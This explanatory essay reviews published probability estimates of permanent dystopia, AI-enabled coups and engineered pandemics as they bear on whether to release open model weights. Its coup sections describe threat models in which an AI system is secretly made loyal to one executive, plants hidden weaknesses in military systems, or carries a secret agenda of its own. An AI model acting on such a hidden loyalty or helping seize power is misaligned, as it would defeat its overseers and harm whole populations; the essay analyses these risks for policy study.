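# Published probability estimates of permanent dystopia and engineered pandemics, and their use in the open-weights debate

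## What do these estimates measure, and why are they compared?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a paid connection. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can add a filter, cut off a customer or shut the service down. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this to copies on other people's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes open-weight releases as irreversible.

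Philosophers, forecasters and panels of experts have estimated the probabilities of two dangers that bear on whether to publish the weights of the strongest AI models. If only a handful of companies or governments have these models, they may gain permanent power over everyone else, but if everyone has them, someone who wants to kill a great many people may get help that no one can switch off. People who argue about open weights compare the estimates for the two dangers.

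The open-weight models at issue are strong. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts their lag behind the best closed models at about four months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

### The case for release and the case against

The argument for release is about monopoly. In July 2026 Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The more than 150 companies that signed it warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves a critical technology with a few providers. Their concern is mostly commercial. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation makes the political argument in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a November 2026 essay for the Journal of Democracy. He argues that a dissident who plans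 a protest with a closed model sends her plans to a company, where a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. She can avoid this by running a model on her own laptop. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need.

The argument against release is about misuse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, answered the letter within days, writing that it is very hard to put guardrails on an open-weight model or monitor its use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. It worries most about biology, where it suspects that attack will outpace defence, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years even in the best case. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, rather than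 a ban on open weights. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers and the British and American government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terror attack as a credible concern. However, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that running and retraining the largest models takes expertise, so the risk from those models lies mainly with well-resourced groups.

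Comparing the two arguments would matter less if a single policy could serve both. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the trade-off: the risk of catastrophic bioweapon misuse would be much lower if only one actor held the dangerous capabilities. The profile suggests avoiding this trade-off by sharing capabilities widely so that society can use them for defence. That works only if safeguards hold, and no one can guarantee that they will once a model is published.

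Releasing weights also does not reliably prevent a monopoly. Anthropic's first concern is an authoritarian state that builds the most powerful model and uses it for conquest or repression. Such a state could train the model in secret, and it would make little difference whether anyone else published weights. The Singapore researchers expect the risks of open and closed weights to vary from model to model. Some models might enable acute misuse if open, some might concentrate a great deal of power if closed, and some might pose major risks either way.

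### Disasters that end and disasters that do not

Many of the published figures concern existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) distinguishes three kinds by the outcome that becomes permanent: extinction; unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Lock-in is the general term for a state of affairs that lasts forever, or nearly so, no matter who opposes it.

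Ord further divides dystopias by who wants them. An undesired dystopia is one that people drift into although nobody wants it. The book-summary site Shortform gives the example of a race for low costs and high incomes that leaves most people in bleak conditions on tiny wages. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its will on everyone else, perhaps using AI to indoctrinate citizens and suppress dissent. In a desired dystopia, most people approve because they cannot see what is wrong. 80,000 Hours does not use this term, but its example of Roman or Victorian moral blind spots becoming permanent policy fits the description.

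Most estimates that people cite in the open-weights debate concern enforced dystopia, which includes stable totalitarianism, a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or forever. A low estimate for stable totalitarianism is therefore not evidence about undesired or desired dystopias. The argument for releasing weights also doesn't cover every kind of dystopia, because more competition seems unlikely to prevent one that competition produces.

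Two further terms describe routes towards the enforced kind. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes a state by relying on AI systems instead of human supporters. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson distinguishes three ways this could happen. Military and government AI systems might openly obey one leader, they might be secretly made to serve someone, or a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest AI. Publishing weights most directly affects the last of these.

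Power concentration is a broader term for a small group gaining unchecked power over everyone else, whether by coup, wealth or control of information. 80,000 Hours defines its extreme form as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. A successful coup in one country would not meet that definition, because no single government makes all those decisions today.

A pandemic or a coup can be severe without permanently damaging civilisation. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and civilisation carried on. The officers who overthrew Chile's elected government in 1973 succeeded completely, but an elected president replaced their regime in 1990. Neither event came near to being existential. An existential pandemic would have to kill everyone or do damage from which civilisation never recovered, and the regime installed by an existential coup would have to spread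 far beyond one state and never end. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who claims that concentrated power leads to catastrophe still has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

80,000 Hours gives three reasons a dystopia could be permanent. Strikes and uprisings would lose their power because rulers with automated economies and armies would not need workers or soldiers. A government of AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death. A single world power would face no rival abroad. These arguments describe how a dystopia could last, but no historical case supports them, and 80,000 Hours says in its profile that the likely harms of concentrated power are clearer from intuition than from analysis.

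Permanence is also hard to verify. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) imagines an observer just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover that looks certain to last. The observer cannot know that it will, so if "existential catastrophe" means an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, nobody can confirm at the time that one has occurred. Extinction is easier to define, but people disagree about how bad it would be. Greaves notes that on some ethical views early extinction would not be enormously bad, though people who hold those views may well still count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

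An engineered pandemic is caused by a pathogen that people have modified or made. Several recent surveys instead cover human-caused epidemics, meaning any outbreak that people start, by accident or on purpose. This category includes escapes of unmodified viruses from laboratories and outbreaks too small to be pandemics. It also includes any engineered pandemic that people release, so the chance of a human-caused epidemic must be at least as high as the chance of such a pandemic.

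Labels for political risks are just as broad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a category called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which is defined to include inequality between those who own powerful AI systems and those who do not. One respondent concluded that centralisation is already here because ten large companies now make up so much of the American stock market. That may well be right, but the respondent was judging economic concentration rather than the risk of a permanent dictatorship.

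### Where the numbers come from

The simplest kind of estimate is a number that one author judges to fit the arguments. Ord's figures are of this kind, as is Davidson's for an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. Ord argues in *The precipice* that a number lets others see where they disagree and improve on it, whereas vague words protect a writer from correction. But the number is only as good as the author's judgement, and readers cannot reproduce it.

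Other authors break the event into steps and multiply their probabilities. For a permanent dictatorship, the steps might be that the technology arrives, that someone tries to seize power with it, that the attempt succeeds and that the regime never falls. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The method shows where people disagree, but small differences at each step can compound into a large one. In an invented example with four steps, someone who gives each step 50% gets a total of about 6%, while someone who gives each step 80% gets about 41%, which is more than six times as high.

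A third method extrapolates from past data. An analyst collects records of epidemics, accidents or attacks, fits a curve relating their size to their frequency, and uses it to estimate how often larger events should occur. This method is suited to pandemics, which have happened many times, but poorly suited to permanent dystopia, which has never happened. Past data may be a poor guide even to ordinary coups. 80,000 Hours observes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but past plotters needed many people to cooperate, and AI might remove that need.

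Surveys gather many judgements and usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The survey of 272 experts used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded.

A forecasting tournament adds a way to check how accurate forecasters are. The organisers put precisely worded questions to many forecasters and score their forecasts once the answers are known. Superforecasters, who often take part, are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in these tournaments. Scoring works well for questions about next year, but a forecast about 2100 can't be scored within anyone's career. A judge could never confirm that a dystopia was permanent, because it could still end later.

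All these methods are sensitive to the wording of the question, and surveys are notorious for it. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. When asked about all human occupations, they gave the same chance only by 2116, a difference of 69 years, even though occupations consist of tasks. One panel's answer about "totalitarianism" may therefore not be comparable with another's about "power concentration".

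### Conditions and medians

An unconditional estimate is the probability of an event, all things considered. A conditional estimate is its probability on the assumption that something else is true, for example that a certain model becomes public. If E is the event and R the release, the two fit together like this:

P(E) = P(E | R) × P(R) + P(E | no R) × P(no R)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 5% chance of an engineered pandemic by some date if the model becomes public and 1% if it stays closed, and puts the chance of release at 50%. The unconditional estimate is then 3%. A developer deciding whether to publish needs the difference between 5% and 1%, which is roughly what policymakers call marginal risk, and has little use for the 3%.

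A conditional estimate measures the effect of a release only roughly, because it can mix that effect with the reasons for the release. If developers tend to publish models that passed their safety tests, then a release is evidence that the model is probably safe, and the forecaster's 5% will understate the risk of publishing an untested model. Greaves deals with a related difficulty in defining catastrophe. She tentatively favours a technique called imaging, in which one supposes that the event happens and changes as little else as possible.

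Medians can mislead in a different way, by hiding extreme outcomes. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds some reassurance in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events, where the median number of deaths in attacks by non-state groups is zero. That is good evidence that most such attackers are incompetent, but it is no evidence about the worst attack, since a list of 100 attacks in which 51 killed nobody and 49 killed a million people each would have the same median. The essay accepts that mass-casualty bioterrorism is possible, and a rare successful attack matters far more to a decision about release than the typical failed one.

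Survey medians hide disagreement in the same way. If six members of an eleven-person panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and five put it at 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 9%. Neither figure shows that the panel is split into two camps. When one panel answers questions about both dystopia and pandemics, the two medians may come from different people, and the ratio between them may not match any panelist's view.

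## How likely is permanent dystopia or an AI-enabled seizure of power?

Few people have published a probability for permanent dystopia or an AI-enabled seizure of power. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan gave one for permanent totalitarianism, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* contains another. Tom Davidson has given one for an AI-enabled coup in the United States. A few surveys have covered political dangers alongside pandemics, but Toby Ord's widely cited table of existential risks has no entry for dystopia.

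The three individual estimates are 5%, 0.3% and 10%. They concern different events over periods of 30 to 1,000 years, and the people who made them attached warnings to all three. The reasons behind the estimates are more useful than the figures, because they show which facts would change an estimate and by how much.

### Caplan's thousand-year estimate

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. The estimate excludes a totalitarian regime that rules half the world for 5,000 years and a world totalitarian government that falls after 900 years.

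The totalitarian states of the twentieth century were short-lived, but Caplan thinks this was mostly not inevitable. Nazi Germany fell after twelve years, but only because it lost a war, and Hitler's own generals had favoured a less aggressive policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while they were starving millions of people. Their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms led to larger and larger changes. In Caplan's account, these leaders could have carried on but no longer wanted to, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

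A totalitarian regime that stays open to the world therefore risks its future leaders losing their faith, while one that shuts itself off, as North Korea has, stops learning from others and falls behind until its neighbours can overwhelm it. A totalitarian world government would face neither risk, because there would be no freer country for its leaders to envy and no rival to overtake it. Caplan regards world government as the most dangerous political development for this reason, and his conditional estimates, which 80,000 Hours quotes in full, follow from this argument.

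| What Caplan assumes | His probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and people keep their reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening arrives, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

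The list includes genetic screening because a regime could use it to keep people inclined toward critical thinking out of the ruling party. But the rules on screening change Caplan's estimate only about threefold, while the number of countries changes it 250-fold.

These figures also imply that Caplan puts the chance of world government at about 20%. Nearly all of his 5% has to come from futures in which the number of countries falls to one, since he gives only 0.1% if the number does not fall. He expects totalitarianism in 25% of those futures, and 25% of 20% is 5%. His evidence for unification is mainly the European Union, which he thinks had already gone perhaps halfway to regional government, and the growing belief that some problems are too big for any one country. He mentions the recent trend towards secession as evidence against it. Someone who accepts the rest of his reasoning but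 gives world government a 2% chance gets a total of about 0.6%.

The 25% estimate has received little scrutiny. A writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, who recommends Caplan's chapter, guesses that even if a world government forms, the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two is "far less than 50%", which is consistent with 1% as well as 25%.

AI plays very little part in Caplan's argument. He doubts that better surveillance alone would make totalitarianism last longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin already kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He sees the secret sceptic who rises through the party as a greater threat to a regime, so he worries more about brain scans, genetic engineering and drugs that would keep an ageing dictator alive. In a 2006 publication, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that one country or bloc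 might make a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan answered in a footnote that modern communications make it highly implausible that the first country could keep its monopoly long enough to do this. He expected any world government to begin democratically and become totalitarian later.

That footnote matters more now than it did in 2008. The short lag between the best closed AI models and the best open ones is some evidence for Caplan, since a lead of a few months gives little monopoly. But how long is "long enough" depends on how fast a lead in AI turns into military power. A few months would mean little if that takes decades, but could be decisive if AI systems can speed up their own development and then design weapons. In that case, Caplan's 5% estimate leaves out an important route to the event it describes.

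In a 2008 post on the blog Econlib, Caplan repeated his 5% estimate and added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. This is consistent with the estimate because he was writing about the reader's own safety, and most of a risk spread over a thousand years falls outside the lifetime of anyone now alive. Several readers objected in the comments that civilisation's long-term future matters too, which is the usual reason for caring about existential risk.

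### The 80,000 Hours calculation

80,000 Hours estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century. Its calculation, which dates from 2024, has three steps:

- a 25% chance that future technology, AI above all, makes it technically possible for a ruler to become permanent;
- a 25% chance that, if so, some leader or group tries;
- a 5% chance that, if they try, they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and entrench their rule.

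The product is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05, or about 0.3%.

The argument for technical possibility is that AI could free a regime from foreign rivals, resistance at home and the problem of succession. The 5% for success is low because a would-be permanent ruler has to solve hard technical problems, defeat fierce opposition and foresee every later social change that might threaten the regime. 80,000 Hours says it expects the rest of the world to resist and has already factored this into the estimate.

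Small changes to the inputs make a large difference. Doubling each input gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.5%, eight times the original, while halving each gives about 0.04%. These results are 64 times apart, and it would be hard to show that either set of inputs is less reasonable than the one 80,000 Hours chose. The inputs are also likely to be correlated, because someone who becomes convinced that very powerful AI will arrive soon and in few hands has reason to raise all three.

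AI has advanced a lot since 2024, which most directly affects technical possibility. Some researchers had already given estimates well above 25%. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post from the research group Forethought, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over 1 in 3. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems improving AI. The post predicts that many new ways of making a regime permanent would follow in quick succession.

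Even if the technology were certain to arrive, the estimate would be only 0.25 × 0.05, or 1.25%. A much higher estimate would require an attempt, or its success, to be more likely than 80,000 Hours supposes.

The profile's own evidence suggests that an attempt is more likely than 25%. Several Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality. Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, put public money into longevity research and had transfusions of young people's blood. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of state dollars on life extension. About a fifth of the world's countries are closed autocracies, where citizens cannot vote for their leaders. If a working method of permanent rule were available for decades, it would be surprising for nobody to try it. Raising this one input from 25% to 90% gives a total of 1.1%. The change has little to do with AI progress, because rulers' desire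 to stay in power is much older than computers.

Whether an attempt to seize power would succeed is harder to judge, since AI progress could help either side. A large lead might let one state overpower the rest, but rivals with nearly equal AI would be better able to stop it. A commenter on the Forethought post argues that actors who lock themselves in will lose to those who keep the ability to change. Caplan makes the same argument about hermit kingdoms, and in both cases it holds only while competitors remain.

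The wording of the last step may also make the total too low. 80,000 Hours lists four routes to stable totalitarianism: conquest of the world, a slow drift of international institutions towards tyranny, the collapse of a democracy, and the permanent loss of one large country to totalitarianism. It suggests that the takeover of one powerful country may even be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Such a regime would not need to dominate other countries, yet the calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which the regime might never have or want. Including this route would raise the estimate, but would also broaden the event to include outcomes in which only part of humanity is trapped.

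### Is permanent rule feasible?

*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that a regime could use AI to keep power over the long term. 80,000 Hours calls it the most extensive discussion of that possibility it has seen. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people can.

Institutions change because their members die, disagree and reinterpret what their founders wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to avoid this. A ruler could store a detailed digital description of a set of goals, with many copies and error correction so that no detail was lost. AI systems devoted to those goals could do the institution's work without ageing or changing their minds, and could move to new hardware as the old wore out. The three think that if such an institution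 could defend itself against every outside threat, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The report examines whether such an institution is feasible and doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build one. It doesn't show that a dictator would win the necessary power, and the same methods could preserve a good constitution as well as a bad one. Its argument supports a high value for technical possibility in the 80,000 Hours calculation, provided that AGI arrives, but gives no reason to change the values for the other two steps.

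### Ord's table has no line for dystopia

Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes unrecoverable dystopia, but his table of risks over the next hundred years gives no separate estimate for it. Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) explains that Ord counts dystopian scenarios among "other anthropogenic risks", meaning other risks that people cause, and gives that whole category a 1 in 50 chance. The other four risks in the category are nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments.

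Ord does not divide the 1 in 50 among the five. If they add up to 2%, the average is 0.4%, so at least one must be 0.4% or more, at least four times the 1 in 1,000 that Ord gives for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Aird suspects that dystopian scenarios and nanotechnology account for much of the total, but this is a guess about what Ord had in mind. Dystopia's share could be anywhere from near zero to nearly 2%.

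A separate estimate of 1 in 30 covers "unforeseen anthropogenic risks", which might include a form of dystopia that no one has imagined.

Even 2% may be too low as an upper limit, because some dystopias may be counted under "unaligned artificial intelligence", which Ord puts at 1 in 10. Aird points out that Ord never says exactly what this category covers. Ord mostly discusses AI systems that seize control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI. If the 1 in 10 includes AI systems that obey a tyrant, the kind of dystopia that people worry about in the open-weights debate is split between that estimate and the 1 in 50. If it does not, the risk from obedient AI may be missing from the table or counted in another category.

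Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the 1 in 50 anywhere from about 0.7% to 6%. Aird doubts that anyone can be even that precise about such events. Ord did not estimate dystopia separately, so no figure in the table is his probability of dystopia. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong surveyed twelve global risks in 2015 and put numbers on several, but judged that bad global governance could not be quantified.

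### Davidson's estimate for a coup in the United States

Coups are easier to forecast than a permanent dystopia because they take place at a definite time and have happened often. In an interview that the Future of Life Institute first published in July 2025 as *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (later carried by The Cognitive Revolution), Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years is about 10%. From existing political trends alone, without AI, he would have put the risk of a coup at around 2%.

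The gap between the two numbers depends on a view of how coups work. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so in a crisis they try to join the winning side. Plotters win by persuading them that the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station, occupy a few important buildings and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it becomes true. A small part of the army can therefore defeat a majority that prefers the old government, as long as the soldiers in that majority don't know that most others agree with them.

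But plotters still need people's cooperation after they seize power. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that had to hand power back because so much of society refused to cooperate. He also distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. That kind of leader depends on judges, officials and police officers, many of whom will refuse to go beyond a certain point. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders who could replace these people with loyal AI systems would no longer face this limit.

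The most extreme case is an army of robots. American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law, and Davidson thinks they would give a president very little help with a coup. But it might be legal to program military robots to obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need the loyalty of only 10% of the robots if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Requiring AI systems to stay out of politics could therefore make a coup easier.

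Davidson's reasons for going as high as 10% are mostly about the United States in 2025. He saw AI capabilities improving fast, a government with little interest in regulating AI companies, and a president expanding his powers through sophisticated legal strategies. He expects a very small number of companies to develop superintelligent AI, and he sees few effective checks on the people who run them. He also cites Elon Musk, who had altered the instructions of the chatbot Grok so that it would promote political views he liked. This is far from a coup, but Davidson takes it as a sign that people who control influential AI systems will use them for their own ends.

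On AXRP, Davidson calls the 10% "very made up" and explains roughly how he reaches it. He considers some of the steps fairly likely, such as power becoming concentrated in a few companies. He thinks two others are less likely and gives each about 40%. One is that someone decides to do something truly outrageous, such as secretly making an AI system loyal to himself, and the other is that the plan then works. Multiplying the two gives 16%, so the remaining steps would have to reduce that by about a third to reach 10%. Davidson adds that the estimate should perhaps be higher, because a coup might come from either a company or the president. If each route had a 10% chance and they were independent, the total would be 19%.

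In the July interview, the host also asked about the next five years, but Davidson would not give a number. He said the risk was real, but only because AI might come to automate AI research. In his scenario, this happens within three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and the seizure of power begins a year after that, which would be 2030 counting from 2025. He noted that AI was much better at programming than at controlling robots, but he did not think this ruled out such a fast scenario. He named robot soldiers as one way it might end.

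### Reasons to expect fewer coups

Davidson raises several objections to his own estimate. Company executives may be unwilling to go as far as a coup. Governments may have noticed the danger and put checks in place by the time the technology is ready. Even a company that had secretly made its best AI model loyal to its chief executive would still not control the armed forces, because hundreds of specialised systems from different suppliers will probably run the drones and robots, rather than one general-purpose model. The disloyal model would have to help design many of these systems and plant a hidden weakness in each, while military contractors checked the designs and security officers looked for foreign spies. Davidson thinks this might turn out to be impossible.

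This objection is a strong reason to think a company coup is less likely, but it hardly changes the likelihood of an executive coup. A president doesn't need to hide anything in the army's software if the law already requires the army's systems to obey him.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested another obstacle. An executive who gives an AI system a secret loyalty has to be confident that it does not already have a secret agenda of its own. Even if he is 95% sure, a one in twenty chance of helping a hostile AI into power is a bad bet for someone who already has a very comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company will already have accepted some of this risk when it released the model, and that adding a secret loyalty might not increase it much. But he conceded that an executive who worries about losing control of his AI would hesitate to rush it into the army. A plotter would need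 to move faster than his competitors, since a coup is much harder if another company's AI runs half the military.

Military coups are rare in mature democracies, which also supports low estimates. But if plotters will soon need much less human help, as Davidson argues, that record is good evidence for his 2% and much weaker evidence about the other eight percentage points.

### Forecasts of American democracy

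Some other forecasts of democratic decline in the United States, made without considering AI, are far above 2%. Lintz (2025), in *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*, collected forecasts as they stood on 8 October 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that scores them for accuracy, gave a 25% chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030. Traders on Manifold, a play-money market, gave a 39% chance that the research institute V-Dem would no longer rate the country a liberal democracy at the end of President Trump's term. However, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 3% chance that Trump would be in power beyond 2028.

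These questions have very different thresholds. A country can lose its rating as a liberal democracy because its courts and press have become less free, even if voters remove the government at the next election. Staying in office beyond the legal limit is much closer to what most people mean by a coup.

Still, if Metaculus's 25% for 2030 was even roughly right, Davidson's 2% over 30 years is too low. He counts the gradual removal of checks and balances as an executive coup, and much the same process would lead forecasters to say that a country had stopped being a democracy. If the 2% is too low, AI also accounts for less of the total danger than the comparison between 2% and 10% suggests.

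Experienced forecasters disagree about how far to trust such figures. A former top trader on Manifold replied to Lintz that the Manifold markets were very biased and that many would be settled subjectively. Long-running markets can also overprice unlikely events. If a market prices an event at 5% and a trader believes the true chance is 1%, she must tie up 95 cents for several years to earn 5 cents by correcting the price. She can earn more elsewhere, so the price stays too high. This could explain why a 1% event trades at 5%, but not the 25% on Metaculus, where nobody has to tie up money. Another commenter defended Metaculus's questions as better made. In the same discussion, someone quoted a leading forecaster who would not go above 5% for an authoritarian takeover until the government openly disobeyed the Supreme Court or at least abolished the Senate's filibuster.

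On Metaculus, 36 forecasters give 13% as the answer to will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (2024). That figure is an estimate of the amount of democracy, not an 87% chance that democracy ends. According to another Metaculus question, 1.047 billion people lived in liberal democracies in 2023, about 13% of the world's population. If the forecasters have that share in mind, they expect it to be about the same five years after AGI.

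### From a coup to a permanent regime

Davidson's 10% estimate is for a coup in one country, regardless of how long the new regime lasts. Getting a probability of permanent dystopia from it would require multiplying it by the chance that the regime becomes permanent and, on the stricter definitions, by the chance that it spreads to the rest of the world. He has not given a number for either chance.

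He does have reasons to think that an American coup would be unusually dangerous. While power in the United States is divided, many of the groups that share it care about democracy, trade or friendly relations with other countries, and its AI companies compete to sell their services abroad at low prices. A dictator could force those companies to charge the rest of the world as much as it would pay, and could run foreign policy purely for advantage. In *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that announced the 2025 report, one author goes further and suggests that the best strategy for anyone who wanted to rule the world might be to first take over the United States, or whichever country leads in AI.

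A coup elsewhere might be more likely but have less effect on the world. Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup, since their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power and AI would only have to entrench the power they already have. He gave no probability for this either. Such a regime could rule its own people permanently without ruling anyone else, a case that the 80,000 Hours calculation seems to leave out.

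According to V-Dem figures that Lintz cites, countries have reversed 73% of the slides towards autocracy that began since the mid-1990s. Those reversals depended on voters, protesters, judges and soldiers who could make a difference, so the figure is a reliable guide to the future only if such people still can.

Organisations have set priorities despite the scarcity of probability estimates. 80,000 Hours used to rank stable totalitarianism as an "emerging challenge", a problem that may be extremely pressing but is not yet well understood. It now ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, without publishing a probability for it. 80,000 Hours could have made this change without abandoning its 0.3% estimate, because extreme power concentration is broader than stable totalitarianism and because it also considers how bad a problem would be, how many people already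 work on it and how much one more person could achieve. An unlikely disaster can therefore still rank near the top of its list.

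## How likely is an engineered pandemic?

Engineered pandemics have attracted more probability estimates than permanent dystopia has, and the estimates vary more widely. The estimates for human extinction or something equally final range from 0.0002% to about 3% over roughly the next hundred years. People disagree less about the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills millions and then ends. None of these estimates is conditional on AI reaching a particular level of ability.

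### The 2008 conference survey

The oldest of these figures come from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an informal survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The survey asked for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Two of the questions concerned the number of deaths in the single biggest engineered pandemic and in the single biggest natural one. The median answers were as follows.

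| Deaths before 2100 | Engineered pandemic | Natural pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 30% | 60% |
| At least 1 billion | 10% | 5% |
| Everyone | 2% | 0.05% |

The participants thought an engineered pandemic was half as likely as a natural one to kill a million people, but 40 times as likely to kill everyone. Their median estimates imply that about one in three engineered pandemics that kill a million people would kill a billion, and that one in five of those would kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the same ratios are one in twelve and one in a hundred.

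Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, although a blank may have meant zero. If 60 people answered a question and another 30 left it blank because they thought the disaster impossible, the published median would be about the 30th-lowest written answer, but the median of all 90 opinions would be about the 15th-lowest. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also more likely than most to expect a catastrophe.

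The survey's list of risks did not include totalitarian world government. Several respondents added it when asked for other risks, but the survey did not collect probabilities for it.

### Ord's 1 in 30

Toby Ord puts the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30. His estimate for natural pandemics is 1 in 10,000. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord argues that natural risks must be low because humans have survived them for so long. He accepts that this argument applies less neatly to pandemics, since air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread. The argument doesn't apply at all to pathogens that nobody could make until recently.

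Ord's case for the higher figure is therefore mostly about the future of biotechnology. In *The precipice*, he writes that the next hundred years of improvements should worry us more than the bioweapons of the twentieth century. He sees no fundamental obstacle to progress. As techniques become cheaper and easier, more people can use them, which raises the chance that one of them wants to do great harm. Ord gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought biological weapons to end humanity.

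He also considers the main evidence against his view, that biological weapons have killed relatively few people. One explanation he offers is that they are unreliable and tend to backfire on whoever uses them. But he adds that a few extreme events cause most of the deaths from war and terrorism, so a record without an extreme event makes the danger look smaller than it is.

These arguments support taking the risk seriously, but they don't show why the figure should be 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 300. Ord says his estimates draw on more knowledge than he could fit into the book. *Exaggerating the risks*, a critique of his treatment of biological risk, objects even to his much lower figure for natural pandemics, 1 in 10,000. It argues that most events have an astronomically small chance of ending humanity's future, so anyone who proposes a figure that high should give a solid argument for it.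 His figure for engineered pandemics is about 300 times as high, so it needs an even stronger argument.

### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three methods

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used three methods to estimate the probability of extinction, which they needed to judge whether preventing it would be a good use of biosecurity money.

Biological attacks have mostly been small. A 2015 risk assessment that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, causing five deaths. States used or may have used biological weapons 18 times between 1915 and 2000. In the worst recorded case from Japan's attacks on Chinese towns, a regional outbreak killed an estimated 30,000 people.

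From this history, the two researchers assume a 1% chance each year of a biological attack that kills thousands to tens of thousands of people. If that rate held for a century, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 63%. However, most of the cases came before the international ban on biological weapons, and the countries responsible no longer have biological weapons programmes. The record also contains no event close to human extinction, so all three methods have to extrapolate well beyond it.

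The first method uses the 2% estimate from the 2008 survey. Respondents were estimating the relevant quantity, the probability of extinction. But their answers were subjective, and nobody had checked whether they were calibrated, meaning that events they call 2% likely happen about 2% of the time.

The second method starts from research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The 2015 assessment, by the firm Gryphon Scientific, put the annual chance that an accident in American research of this kind would start a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie then make three adjustments:

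- They double the figure, because the assessment found deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents.
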